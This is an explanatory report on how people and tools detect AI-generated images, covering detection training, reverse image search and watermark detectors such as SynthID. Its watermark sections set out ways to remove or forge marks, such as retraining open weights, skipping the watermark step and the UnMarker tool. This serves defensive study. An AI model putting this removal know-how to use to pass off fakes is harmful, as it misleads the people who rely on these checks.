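Confidence does not reliably predict skill. More confident people did better on the portraits, but the link was weak in a 2025 experiment on a wider range of pictures, with a correlation of 0.12 for AI images. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, found that overconfidence in spotting AI videos was associated with intending to share them.

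### What training achieves

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, some of whom got no lesson. People without a lesson recognised 61.3% of the AI images, compared with 68.8% for those who read tips on five kinds of flaw and 74.3% for those who also saw an example of each flaw. The other three lessons were a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how generators work, and they made no clear difference.

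Two weeks later, the group that had seen examples scored 68.4% and the group without a lesson scored 63.5%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Only about 130 people per group took the second test, so a small lasting benefit is possible.

Guo and colleagues gave 524 people a video and practice questions on either flaws in general or the flaws of the one generator used in that person's test. The general lesson barely changed accuracy on single GPT-5 images (75.1% before, 75.7% after), while the lesson on GPT-5's own flaws raised it from 82.0% to 93.9%. When 342 of the participants took another test five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group.

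The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the gain. It also gave people information about which generator made a picture, which they rarely have online. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, probably because people looked for flaws this model doesn't produce.

### The cost of suspicion

The general lesson also made people more likely to call real photographs fake in the tests on three of the five generators. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect from earlier training by Chen and colleagues in 2025, which raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points.

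Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the pictures people see are fake. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake and the training works as it did in that experiment. People would catch about 20 more fakes and wrongly doubt about 495 more photographs. The two numbers would be equal if a fifth of the pictures were fake, so the training could help a fact-checker but mislead someone looking at holiday photographs.

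Geissler and colleagues concluded that their lessons did not increase doubt about real images, but their results don't rule out an increase. People who had seen the illustrated tips recognised 80.0% of the photographs as real, while people who had no lesson recognised 84.0%. The statistical analysis was consistent with a drop of up to about 9 percentage points.

People doubt many photographs even without a lesson. The totals from Microsoft's quiz imply that players called about 40% of the real photographs fake.

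Suspicion also helps anyone who wants to deny genuine evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport in Detroit was made with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, warns that general distrust can lead people to reject true information they dislike.

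### Why teach it anyway

Training can help people judge images without making them more suspicious of real ones. In 2024, Kamali and Gerstner's team gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson. Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mostly because of a 14-point rise on real photographs. The 4-point rise on AI images could be due to chance. The lesson included seven real photographs with ordinary faults, such as compression marks and uneven focus, to show that a flaw doesn't always mean AI. The study was small and did not test whether the gains lasted.

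It also helps to teach people how much a flaw, or the lack of one, proves. Six fingers on a hand are strong evidence of a fake, but a picture with no visible flaws may be a fake that the forger chose carefully. Teaching both points gives people a reason to look closely without encouraging them to accept every flawless picture or reject every odd one.

People can still look for flaws when other checks are unavailable, and they can pool what they notice. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss suspicious pictures and videos.

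Judging an image by eye is sometimes too risky. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI image showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late.

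## Reverse image search

Reverse image search can work on a fake with no visible flaws, because it looks for other copies of the picture rather than mistakes. The results show where the picture has appeared before, and the user has to work out from those pages whether its caption is true.

### Finding copies of a picture

A reverse image search engine reduces each picture it finds on the web to a short code, or fingerprint, and stores the fingerprint in an index with the page's address and the date. When someone uploads a picture, the engine calculates its fingerprint the same way, finds the closest ones in the index and returns their pages. Comparing the image files directly would miss most copies, because websites shrink and recompress pictures.

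TinEye, a Canadian service that opened in 2008, finds resized, cropped and edited copies of a picture, but usually not a different photograph of the same subject. Its method is proprietary, but average hashing, a simple public method, shows the principle. This method shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The example below uses nine squares, read row by row, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

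| Picture | Brightness of the squares | Average | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 200, 190, 60, 180, 90, 50, 70, 40, 30 | 101 | 110100000 | – |
| Brighter copy with a white logo in one corner | 220, 210, 80, 200, 110, 70, 90, 60, 240 | 142 | 110100001 | 1 |
| Unrelated photograph | 50, 180, 200, 40, 60, 190, 170, 80, 70 | 116 | 011001100 | 5 |

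Brightening every square by 20 changes no bits, because the average rises too. Only the logo changes one.

A common version of this method uses 64 squares, and two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of the 64 bits. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the chance of two unrelated pictures differing in ten or fewer would be about one in 100 million. An index of ten billion pictures would still produce about 100 false matches per search, so a large engine needs longer fingerprints or a second comparison. Cropping or mirroring a picture moves its contents into different squares, which engines can allow for by fingerprinting parts of the picture separately.

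### Finding pictures that look alike

Google Lens, the search tool in Google's apps and the Chrome browser, also returns similar pictures and information about the objects or text in the image. Systems of this kind usually turn each picture into a vector, a list of numbers like those that many newer pixel detectors use. They then compare two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

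If each picture were represented by a vector of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.

The software then needs a threshold for deciding whether two pictures match. *COVE* (2025), which checks picture captions, uses Google's image search to find web pages and keeps a page's caption only if the page's picture is similar enough to the one being checked. If a kept caption is identical to the caption being checked, COVE accepts that caption as accurate. This works when the pages come from reliable newspapers, but on social media, where many accounts copy the same false caption, the rule would accept it.

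Similarity matching helps people identify a building or street from other photographs of it, but it can also match photographs of different places that look alike, such as two crowded beaches. *EviScene* (2026), a system for checking pictures, therefore instructs its AI agent to treat search results as possible matches, open the pages, and establish the event, place and date separately.

### Old pictures and edited ones

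Reverse image search is most useful when an old photograph or video has a false caption. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) gives several examples. People shared footage of a crowded beach that appears to be in Goa, India, as asylum seekers arriving in Dover. Others shared a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India flight that crashed in June 2025, and a crowd from December 2023 as mourners at Pope Francis's funeral in April 2025. Finding one copy reliably dated before the event is enough to disprove captions like the last two. The earliest copy shows that the picture existed by that date, but not when it was taken.

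Reverse image search can expose old AI fakes in the same way. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes an AI clip, online since 2025, that people reused in October 2026 as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. The older copies disproved the new caption even if viewers couldn't tell that the explosion was AI-made.

A search can also expose an edited photograph by finding the original for comparison. In January 2026, people could do this with the White House's altered picture of an arrest, because the homeland security secretary had already posted the original. A search can expose a still picture animated by AI in the same way. Full Fact's *Artificial intelligence* page lists a fake video, made from an old image, of an attack on people with an anti-fascist flag.

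Reverse image search can find the original of an edited photograph only if the original is online. In one example collected by Yu and colleagues, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to hide a fire hazard, and that person may have had the only copy of the original. A forger can also run a search before posting a fake to find out whether the original is easy to trace.

### When a search finds nothing

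A newly generated scene has no earlier copy to find, whether it came from a closed service or an open-weight model, and neither does a photograph taken an hour ago. *EviScene* therefore treats an empty result as evidence only that this search found no match, and a tool failure as no evidence.

If a search finds 70% of recycled photographs, an empty result reduces the odds that a picture is recycled to 30% of what they were. It doesn't change the odds that the picture is a new photograph rather than a new AI image, because the search would find neither.

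Checking a picture sometimes requires evidence that a reverse image search can't provide. After an earthquake in December 2025, a fake picture showed damage to Carlisle Bridge. At best, a search could have found older photographs of the intact bridge, which would not have shown whether the earthquake had damaged it that night. Network Rail settled the question by inspecting the bridge.

Real and generated material can also appear in the same post. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page describes a claim about attacks on Riyadh airport that people illustrated with AI footage and an old video of Dubai airport. Tracing the Dubai video would discredit that part of the evidence but wouldn't show that the other footage was AI-generated.

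Reverse image search works less well for video. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), researchers ran 16 frames from each video through Google Lens and checked the first ten results for each frame. This gave them up to 160 pages per video, but they found the source in only 26% of cases. Repeated text searches for the people, places and events in the video found the source up to 60% of the time, with at most six candidates examined. Lens can match a frame that appears online as a thumbnail or cover image, but search engines don't reliably index the frames inside a video.

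### How many fakes are recycled, edited or generated

The usefulness of reverse image search depends partly on which kinds of fakes people share. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) used 83 trained raters to classify the claims in about 136,000 English-language fact-checks, the latest from November 2023. About 80% of recent claims relied on an image, video or audio recording. False context, often an unaltered photograph with a misleading caption, was the most common deception involving images and still made up the majority when the study ended.

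AI images were rare in these fact-checks until the spring of 2023. By the end of the study, they were nearly as common as each of the two main kinds of conventional editing, which changed either the scene or the text in it. At the same time, fewer fact-checks of altered images showed the original. Dufour and colleagues suggest that AI images may explain part of this decline, since a generated scene has no original to find.

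Fact-checks that mentioned a reverse image search nearly always reported a successful one. The researchers think fact-checkers usually leave out the searches that fail, so these articles can't show how often reverse image search works.

AI fakes have become much more common since then. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the charity suspected AI in four fact-checks published in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, although it described this as anecdotal. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published that October, reports that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity was checking. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), from the website of a verification tool, gives a higher share worldwide, with AI in 1,229 of 3,876 claims (32%) between January and July 2026.

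Both shares include claims without pictures, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for images in the earlier study. AI's share of fact-checked pictures is probably higher than its share of all claims. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and may favour striking AI fakes over dull captions. Even so, most of Full Fact's work concerns other kinds of falsehood. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) describes a Full Fact report that found misleading use of genuine information was more common than fabrication.

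The number of fakes is also a poor measure of the harm they do. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, including audio and false statements by chatbots. They judged that 94 created a substantially false impression, but that only 46 could contribute to a specific harm, such as financial scams, social unrest or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential. These are judgements about possible effects in a selection of examples, so they don't show how many AI fakes cause harm.

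### What the results contain

A reverse image search for a misleading picture can return many copies with the same false caption. For *From Verification to Amplification* (2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues ran 95 misleading images through Google's reverse image search seven times each over 15 days. The searches returned 34,486 results, or about 52 per search, and less than 30% of them debunked the image. Many of the others were irrelevant or repeated the falsehood.

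The results improved at first and later worsened. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor early results to "data voids", periods when a search engine has little reliable material on a subject. A new fake may therefore spread before a search can return anything useful, and this is most likely to affect readers who check a picture right away.

One alternative is to search only pictures that fact-checkers have already investigated. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that compares images on a web page with a database of known fakes and warns the user about matches. Such a search avoids pages that repeat the false caption, but it cannot detect a fake that nobody has debunked.

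AI summaries make misleading results harder to notice. Google Lens sometimes puts an "AI overview" above its links, so users may read an answer before they see any sources. In August 2025, Full Fact used Google Lens to search stills from misleading videos and found at least ten clips for which the summaries missed the fake or gave false information. In four cases they repeated captions that Full Fact had debunked, including the one that placed the Goa crowd on Dover Beach. For two frames taken moments apart in video game footage, one summary described an anti-missile system and the other a SpaceX rocket.

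Google told Full Fact that the errors arose because the summary drew on pages in the search results that combined a matching picture with false information. If so, a search can match the picture correctly and still give a wrong answer. Shaban (2025) reported misleading Lens summaries the same month in *AI hallucination*, written for the Ghanaian fact-checking site GhanaFact.

The problem recurred after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* reports that a Lens summary identified an AI-made picture as a still from a BBC report and linked to a BBC article. The Independent noted that the article didn't contain the picture, so anyone who opened the link could have found the mistake.

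Publishing a correction doesn't always fix AI chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave false information about fake content both before and after the charity had written about it.

Generated pictures are also entering the collections that people search for comparison. In 2024, Google image searches for "baby peacock" returned many AI pictures of birds that looked nothing like real chicks. Someone checking whether a photograph shows a real animal or place could now compare it with a fake. Having generated pictures in these collections also makes some old fakes easier to trace, as with the mushroom cloud, so the checker needs a matching page that gives a reliable date and source.

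### Does searching improve people's judgement?

Searching online can make people more likely to believe false news. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first (*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*). Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that, among 3,006 participants, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results.

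This experiment tested articles and ordinary web searches, so its 19% figure doesn't apply to pictures. But reverse image search could have a similar effect, since Lin and colleagues found in their audit that many image results repeat the original falsehood.

In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested reverse image search more directly, in an experiment on a website resembling Facebook. They taught most of the 1,419 people in the final sample how to do a reverse image search. Participants then rated four posts, each with a genuine, unedited photograph and a caption that was accurate in two posts and false in the other two.

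Some participants earned a dollar or a badge for each picture they searched, and others earned the same for each correct judgement. The table shows how much more credible they found the accurate posts than the false ones, on a scale from −4 to 4, where zero means no difference. The last column shows how many people didn't right-click any picture a week later, after the rewards had ended. Right-clicking opens the browser menu that offers an image search.

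| Reward after the lesson | Score at first | Score a week later | No right-clicks a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.68 | 40% |
| Badge for searching | 0.07 | 0.54 | 41% |
| $1 for searching | 0.25 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Badge for a correct answer | −0.21 | 0.94 | 43% |
| $1 for a correct answer | 0.02 | 0.93 | 41% |

Paying people to search gave the best result at first, but the improvement was small. In the paid group, 86% of people right-clicked all four pictures, yet their average score was only 0.25 out of 4. A right-click doesn't prove that someone completed a search, and people who did search still had to choose which results to trust.

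A week later, the people rewarded for correct answers did better. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a more lasting gain in judgement, but some participants may simply have remembered the answers. Participants had learned immediately from the rewards which answers were right, and four of the six posts in the second test were the same as before.

The paper compares different rewards after a lesson on reverse image search, but it does not compare people who had the lesson with people who did not, so it does not show whether the lesson itself helps. It also tested only genuine photographs with true or false captions, where a search has something to find, so results for new AI images could be worse.

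Everyone in the experiment used a computer, because reverse image search is harder on a phone. Geissler and colleagues also point out that people must run a new search for every suspicious picture, which takes time and mental effort. This burden matters most to someone scrolling through a feed on a phone.

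## Watermark detectors

Unlike a reverse image search, a watermark detector doesn't need an earlier published copy of the picture. The company behind a generator hides a signal in each picture, and software designed to detect that signal can look for it even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture.

As generators become more realistic, they may weaken the accidental traces that pixel detectors use, but they don't weaken a watermark, which developers add on purpose. A watermark can also keep the total variation distance between AI images and photographs large, which raises the limit on how well a detector can perform. Both advantages apply only to images that carry the mark.

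### How software writes and reads the mark

Google's SynthID was the first image watermark in use on a very large scale. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe it as a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns almost the same picture with small changes to its pixels. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score for how likely it is to contain the mark. Google trains the two together:

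1. The encoder turns a picture x into a marked version, f(x).
2. Software applies a random everyday edit τ, such as cropping or compression, to both versions.
3. The decoder g scores both, and receives a penalty ℓ for missing the mark or for reporting one in the unmarked version.
4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the average penalty.

Training therefore minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

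where d measures how different two pictures look to a person and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark easier to read but may spoil the picture. Google's staff test this by looking at a picture with and without the mark and guessing which is which. They aim for a mark that they identify only about half the time. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures are the hardest to mark invisibly, and Gowal and colleagues mention leaving nearly uniform images unmarked as an option.

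Some other methods add the watermark while the generator is making the picture. They can avoid any loss of quality, but each is tied to a particular generator. Google chose to watermark finished pictures so that one encoder and one detector could serve all its models, including future ones.

The mark can also carry a message, such as which model or customer made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. In tests with edits of random strength, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were spread evenly across pictures, it would read all 136 bits correctly in about 57% of them (0.9959¹³⁶). Errors probably cluster in heavily edited pictures, which would raise that share. Google handles detection separately, so the decoder can still find the mark when the message is garbled.

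### Choosing the threshold

To turn the decoder's score into an answer, somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues recommend keeping a collection of n pictures known to be unmarked and comparing each new picture with them:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector reports a mark if p is at or below a chosen level. The false positive rate then stays at or below that level, as long as the new pictures resemble the collection. If the collection has 9,999 pictures and four of them score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, and a detector set to 0.1% reports a mark. With n pictures in the collection, p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of one in a million requires about a million unmarked pictures. The developers can run a similar test against a collection of marked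 pictures and have the detector give no answer in unclear cases.

Small error rates matter because people use the detector so often. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If half of those concerned unmarked pictures, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 500 false reports a day. In the FAQ for its public detector, SynthID.com, Google acknowledges that false alarms happen "in very rare cases". *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports finding no accuracy rates in the site's documents.

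### Which edits the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven published watermarking models. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 edits that are easy to make on a phone or computer, such as rotation, cropping, compression, filters and added text. They set every detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of marked pictures that SynthID-O and its best competitor in each row still detected.

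| Edits | SynthID-O | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All, at the strongest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Colour changes, strongest | 100% | 99.8% |
| Rotation, cropping and similar, strongest | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined, strongest | 98.06% | 55.96% |

StegaStamp, the competitor that did best on colour, detected only about 15% of its marks after the strongest rotations and crops. Human raters also noticed flaws in its pictures more often than in any other model's.

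Google tested its own product, but not the version that marks pictures in its services. The tests covered ordinary edits, not deliberate attacks. Even so, a detection rate above 99% at a false positive rate of 0.1% is far better than any pixel detector has achieved on pictures that people have shared.

Some companies' watermarks are less durable than others. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, according to a comparison of detection tools by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed fakes made with Meta's own generator after they were cropped.

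### What an attacker can get hold of

Someone attacking a watermark usually wants to remove it from a fake or forge it on a genuine picture. How hard this is depends on the attacker's access. Gowal and colleagues distinguish people who can only submit a picture and see the answer from people who have the encoder or decoder on their own computer. They consider perfect security impossible. For SynthID, whose networks Google keeps private, they therefore aim to make attacks by outsiders take too many resources to carry out on a large scale.

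One defence is to limit how often people can use the detector. SynthID.com has a daily limit, bans bulk checks by software and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. These measures hinder an attacker who needs thousands of trials, but they do little against a forger with a single picture, who needs only one check to learn that the detector finds no mark.

Google can update the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in pictures already online. Any weakness in the encoder therefore stays in every picture it has marked, though better decoders may find marks that earlier ones missed.

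If a company published its watermark encoder and decoder, anyone could study them. Gowal and colleagues expect this would make the watermark particularly easy to remove, and think the priority should then be to prevent forgery. Publishing one version could also help people attack the company's private versions, because related models tend to have similar weaknesses.

### Marks in downloadable generators

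With many open-weight generators, a forger can leave out the watermark instead of attacking it. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022, its code made the picture and then ran a separate program to add the watermark, so users could skip the second step. The watermark code for FLUX.2 [dev] has the same weakness.

SynthID has this limitation too, since its encoder works on finished pictures. Nvidia uses SynthID and publishes the weights of image models. A picture that someone makes at home with those weights carries a SynthID watermark only if that person also runs the encoder.

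Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, tried to close this gap by building the mark into the generator. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, and its last component, also called a decoder, turns that version into pixels. They trained this component further so that every picture it produced contained the same 48-bit signature, which left no separate step to omit. The detector read 48 bits from a picture and counted how many matched the signature. If an unmarked picture's bits behaved like fair coin tosses, the chance of at least 41 matches would be about one in 3.2 million. Gowal and colleagues caution that the bits usually don't behave this way, so they set thresholds with real pictures.

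The signature usually remained detectable after the picture was edited. The detector found it in more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, at a false positive rate below one in a million. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to erase the signature by training the generator further, picture quality suffered.

Hu and colleagues reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that fine-tuning could remove the watermark from the generator without making its images look worse. This is possible because the signature is in the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

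People may also remove a watermark by accident, because fine-tuning a generator on a new style can erase it. *SleeperMark* (2025) describes a way to train the hidden message separately from what the model learns about the content of pictures, so that the message survives later fine-tuning. The message appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A company can use it to prove that somebody copied its model, but it doesn't help a reader check a picture, because a forger's prompt won't contain the trigger.

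In early 2026, researchers at Meta proposed DistSeal, which first trains a watermarking model on the compressed version of the picture and then teaches the generator to produce the mark itself. This is faster than marking finished pictures. As with Stable Signature, users can't skip the watermark by leaving out a separate program, but they can still train the weights further.

To last, a watermark would have to be so tied to the generator's abilities that removing it also ruined the pictures. No public method has been shown to do this against someone who has the weights and is willing to retrain them. Gowal and colleagues list security for open models, where the attacker has full access to the model, among the problems that still need work.

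### The spread of SynthID

Google launched its SynthID watermark in August 2023 as a prototype for some Imagen customers, according to TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?*. In May 2025 it announced a detector for journalists, media professionals and researchers, and that November it let everyone check images in the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). OpenAI adopted the watermark in May 2026. Google opened the detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. The detector will soon cover pictures from Apple too, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

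Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that more than 10 billion images and video frames had been marked. Google reported more than 100 billion marked images and videos on 19 May 2026 and more than 180 billion by October. The first figure includes single frames and the others whole videos, so they are not strictly comparable. Google's two figures imply about 570 million new items a day, or several hundred for each request to check one.

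Wider adoption has made checking simpler. Before October, someone with a suspicious picture might have had to check for Google's mark in Gemini and for OpenAI's on a separate OpenAI page, although both companies used SynthID. One site now covers both, but checking for Meta's mark still requires Meta's tool.

### What "not detected" means

If a fake has no mark that SynthID.com can find, it may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have destroyed the mark.

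A result of "not detected" is more reassuring when a larger share of AI-made pictures carry a readable mark. If that share is s, the result multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by about 1 − s. In the table, the picture is equally likely to be real or AI-made before the check.

| Share of fakes with a readable mark | Chance that the picture is AI-made after "not detected" |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
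| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

The last row describes a picture that, if fake, must have come from an unmarked open-weight model. A detector finds no watermark in any of these fakes, and finds none in nearly all photographs, so the result gives no information. Nobody knows which row fits pictures in general. Google's 180 billion items don't settle the question, because they include everything people made for fun or for work, and someone who plans to deceive has a reason to avoid marked generators.

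A positive result is much stronger evidence. If half of fakes carry a readable watermark and the false positive rate is 0.1%, a detection multiplies the odds that AI made or edited the picture by 0.5/0.001, or 500. The factor for the best detector in the tests by Yu and colleagues is about 38. Even if only one fake in ten carried a watermark, the factor would be 100.

### SynthID in the news

In July 2026, a picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. He had been largely absent from public view, and people were already speculating about his health. Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in the picture, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID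 watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

The watermark also exposed a fake image of the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that the watermark showed the image came from OpenAI's tools. Four months earlier, before OpenAI adopted SynthID, an image from those tools would not have had the watermark.

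The White House's altered photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong is an example of how watermark detection can go wrong. The original showed her composed during her arrest, and the altered version showed her crying. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three attempts to check the altered photograph through the Gemini app in January 2026.

In the first attempt, the journalists uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and the original photograph. Gemini reported SynthID marks in the first two and identified the third as the original. In the second attempt, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the altered picture authentic and described the crying woman as stoic. In the third, it found no mark.

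Google's staff could not reproduce the first result and offered no explanation. Neither the journalists nor a reader relying only on Gemini's answers could tell whether the first check had wrongly detected a watermark or the third had missed one. Nobody disputed that the image was doctored, and the White House called it a meme.

Some errors may occur because Gemini is a chatbot that calls the detector and then writes its own answer. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found such an error in July 2026. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) had Gemini make a picture of a robot and took a photograph of a person himself. He also made a video of each. He uploaded a real and a generated item, in varying order, to four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when he asked about the second, so it reported watermarks in real pictures and missed them in its own.

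Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. The error doesn't fully explain the earlier case, in which Gemini gave different results for files in the same chat. SynthID.com avoids this kind of mistake by showing the detector's result without a chatbot in between.

Two weeks after that site opened, Full Fact reported on the five politicians' pictures that led Google to update it. Such a result may be a false alarm, or it may arise because the label "made or edited with AI" covers very different things. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected mark means that AI made or edited all or part of a picture, so a photograph of a real event that someone has retouched with an AI tool can get the same label as an invented scene.

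Google Photos, for example, adds SynthID to pictures edited with its Magic Editor. MSPoweruser's *Google Photos' SynthID AI labels on AI content* notes that very small edits may go unmarked. A person posting a photograph may not know that a colleague or a phone app has edited it. Whether or not that happened in these five cases, someone who takes the label to mean "fake" could reject a genuine picture.

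### Disputes over removal and forgery

Outside researchers have repeatedly reported breaking image watermarks. In 2023 Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested the schemes then available and said "We broke all of them", according to TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. In the same study, researchers also added watermarks to pictures that people had made.

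In 2025 Kassis and Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo, published UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks. Even the most resistant scheme they tested detected no more than 43% of its marked pictures after UnMarker had altered them. They also reported a 79% success rate against Google's SynthID, which Google disputed. At that time only Google and its selected testers could use SynthID's detector freely, so the claim was hard for others to check. In April 2026 Google denied a developer's claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID.

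Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (29 July 2026) took a view closer to Google's, although its headline adds that the mark doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation. A similarly titled French article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, also describes the mark as particularly resistant to editing and compression, but names poor compatibility between platforms as a main weakness.

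These accounts can all be partly right. A watermark can survive everything ordinary users do to a picture and still fail against a specialist. Surviving ordinary use matters more for most fakes, because many people who share them don't know the mark exists, while resisting specialists matters more for planned deceptions.

Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attacker. Their proof assumes that the attacker can do two things:

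- Judge quality: the attacker can tell whether a picture is still a good response to the original prompt.
- Make random changes: the attacker can alter the picture in small steps that often keep it good, and enough of these steps can lead to practically any other good response.

A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of all the good pictures for a prompt, since otherwise it would flag many unmarked ones. After enough random steps, the attacker's picture is close to a random choice from all the good ones, so the chance that the detector still finds a mark is about equal to its false positive rate, say 0.1%. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works.

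The second assumption is easier to doubt, because small changes to a real picture may take a very long time to reach the full range of good alternatives. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the attacker keeps the same picture. A forger who wants any convincing image of a flooded street may not mind, but someone who wants to keep a particular face and setting would. A watermark that some people can remove is also still useful against those who can't or don't try.

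Forging a watermark may do more damage than removing one, because it can discredit authentic material. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) warns that once the public trusts AI labels, someone who can place them on real content can get it dismissed. An analysis of watermarking from the Council on Foreign Relations raises the same concern about state propagandists labeling pictures of real events as AI-generated.

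To prevent forgery, Google makes each mark depend on the picture, so a mark copied from one image shouldn't work on another. Gowal and colleagues also describe storing a fingerprint of each generated picture, much as a reverse image search engine does. A forged mark would then fail unless the picture also matched an image from Google's generators. Storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, so the company might keep them only for a limited time.

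### Do watermarks create false confidence?

The strongest argument against watermarks is that people may wrongly trust pictures that don't have them. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion article for TIME, that marks and detectors may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. Three days after SynthID.com opened, the Polish magazine iMagazine made a similar point about it in *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026), whose headline calls the detector a trap that gives malicious actors the best certificate of authenticity.

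An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, considered a proposal to put a red border around every AI image. It argued that this might work if one company controlled the technology, people could easily trace pictures online, and real photographs vastly outnumbered generated ones. Because much of the technology is open source, the essay predicted that such laws would make unmarked deepfakes more believable.

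*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) supports part of this with an experiment on news headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did people who had seen no warnings. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were also labeled as verified by fact-checkers. A watermark result that people look up for themselves may affect them differently than a warning on a headline.

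Whether a detector helps on balance depends on how many fakes carry marks and on what people believed before. Suppose people see 500 fakes and believe half of them without a detector, but with one they reject every marked fake and make the mistake Ziv fears, believing every unmarked one. The detector then reduces the number of fakes they believe only if more than 250 are marked.

| Share of fakes with a mark | Fakes believed without a detector | Fakes believed with a detector |
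|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 100 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 |
| 20% | 250 | 400 |

In this example, the detector does harm when fewer than half of the fakes have a watermark. The result is better if people understand that a missing watermark proves little, because they then stay as doubtful about unmarked pictures as they were before.

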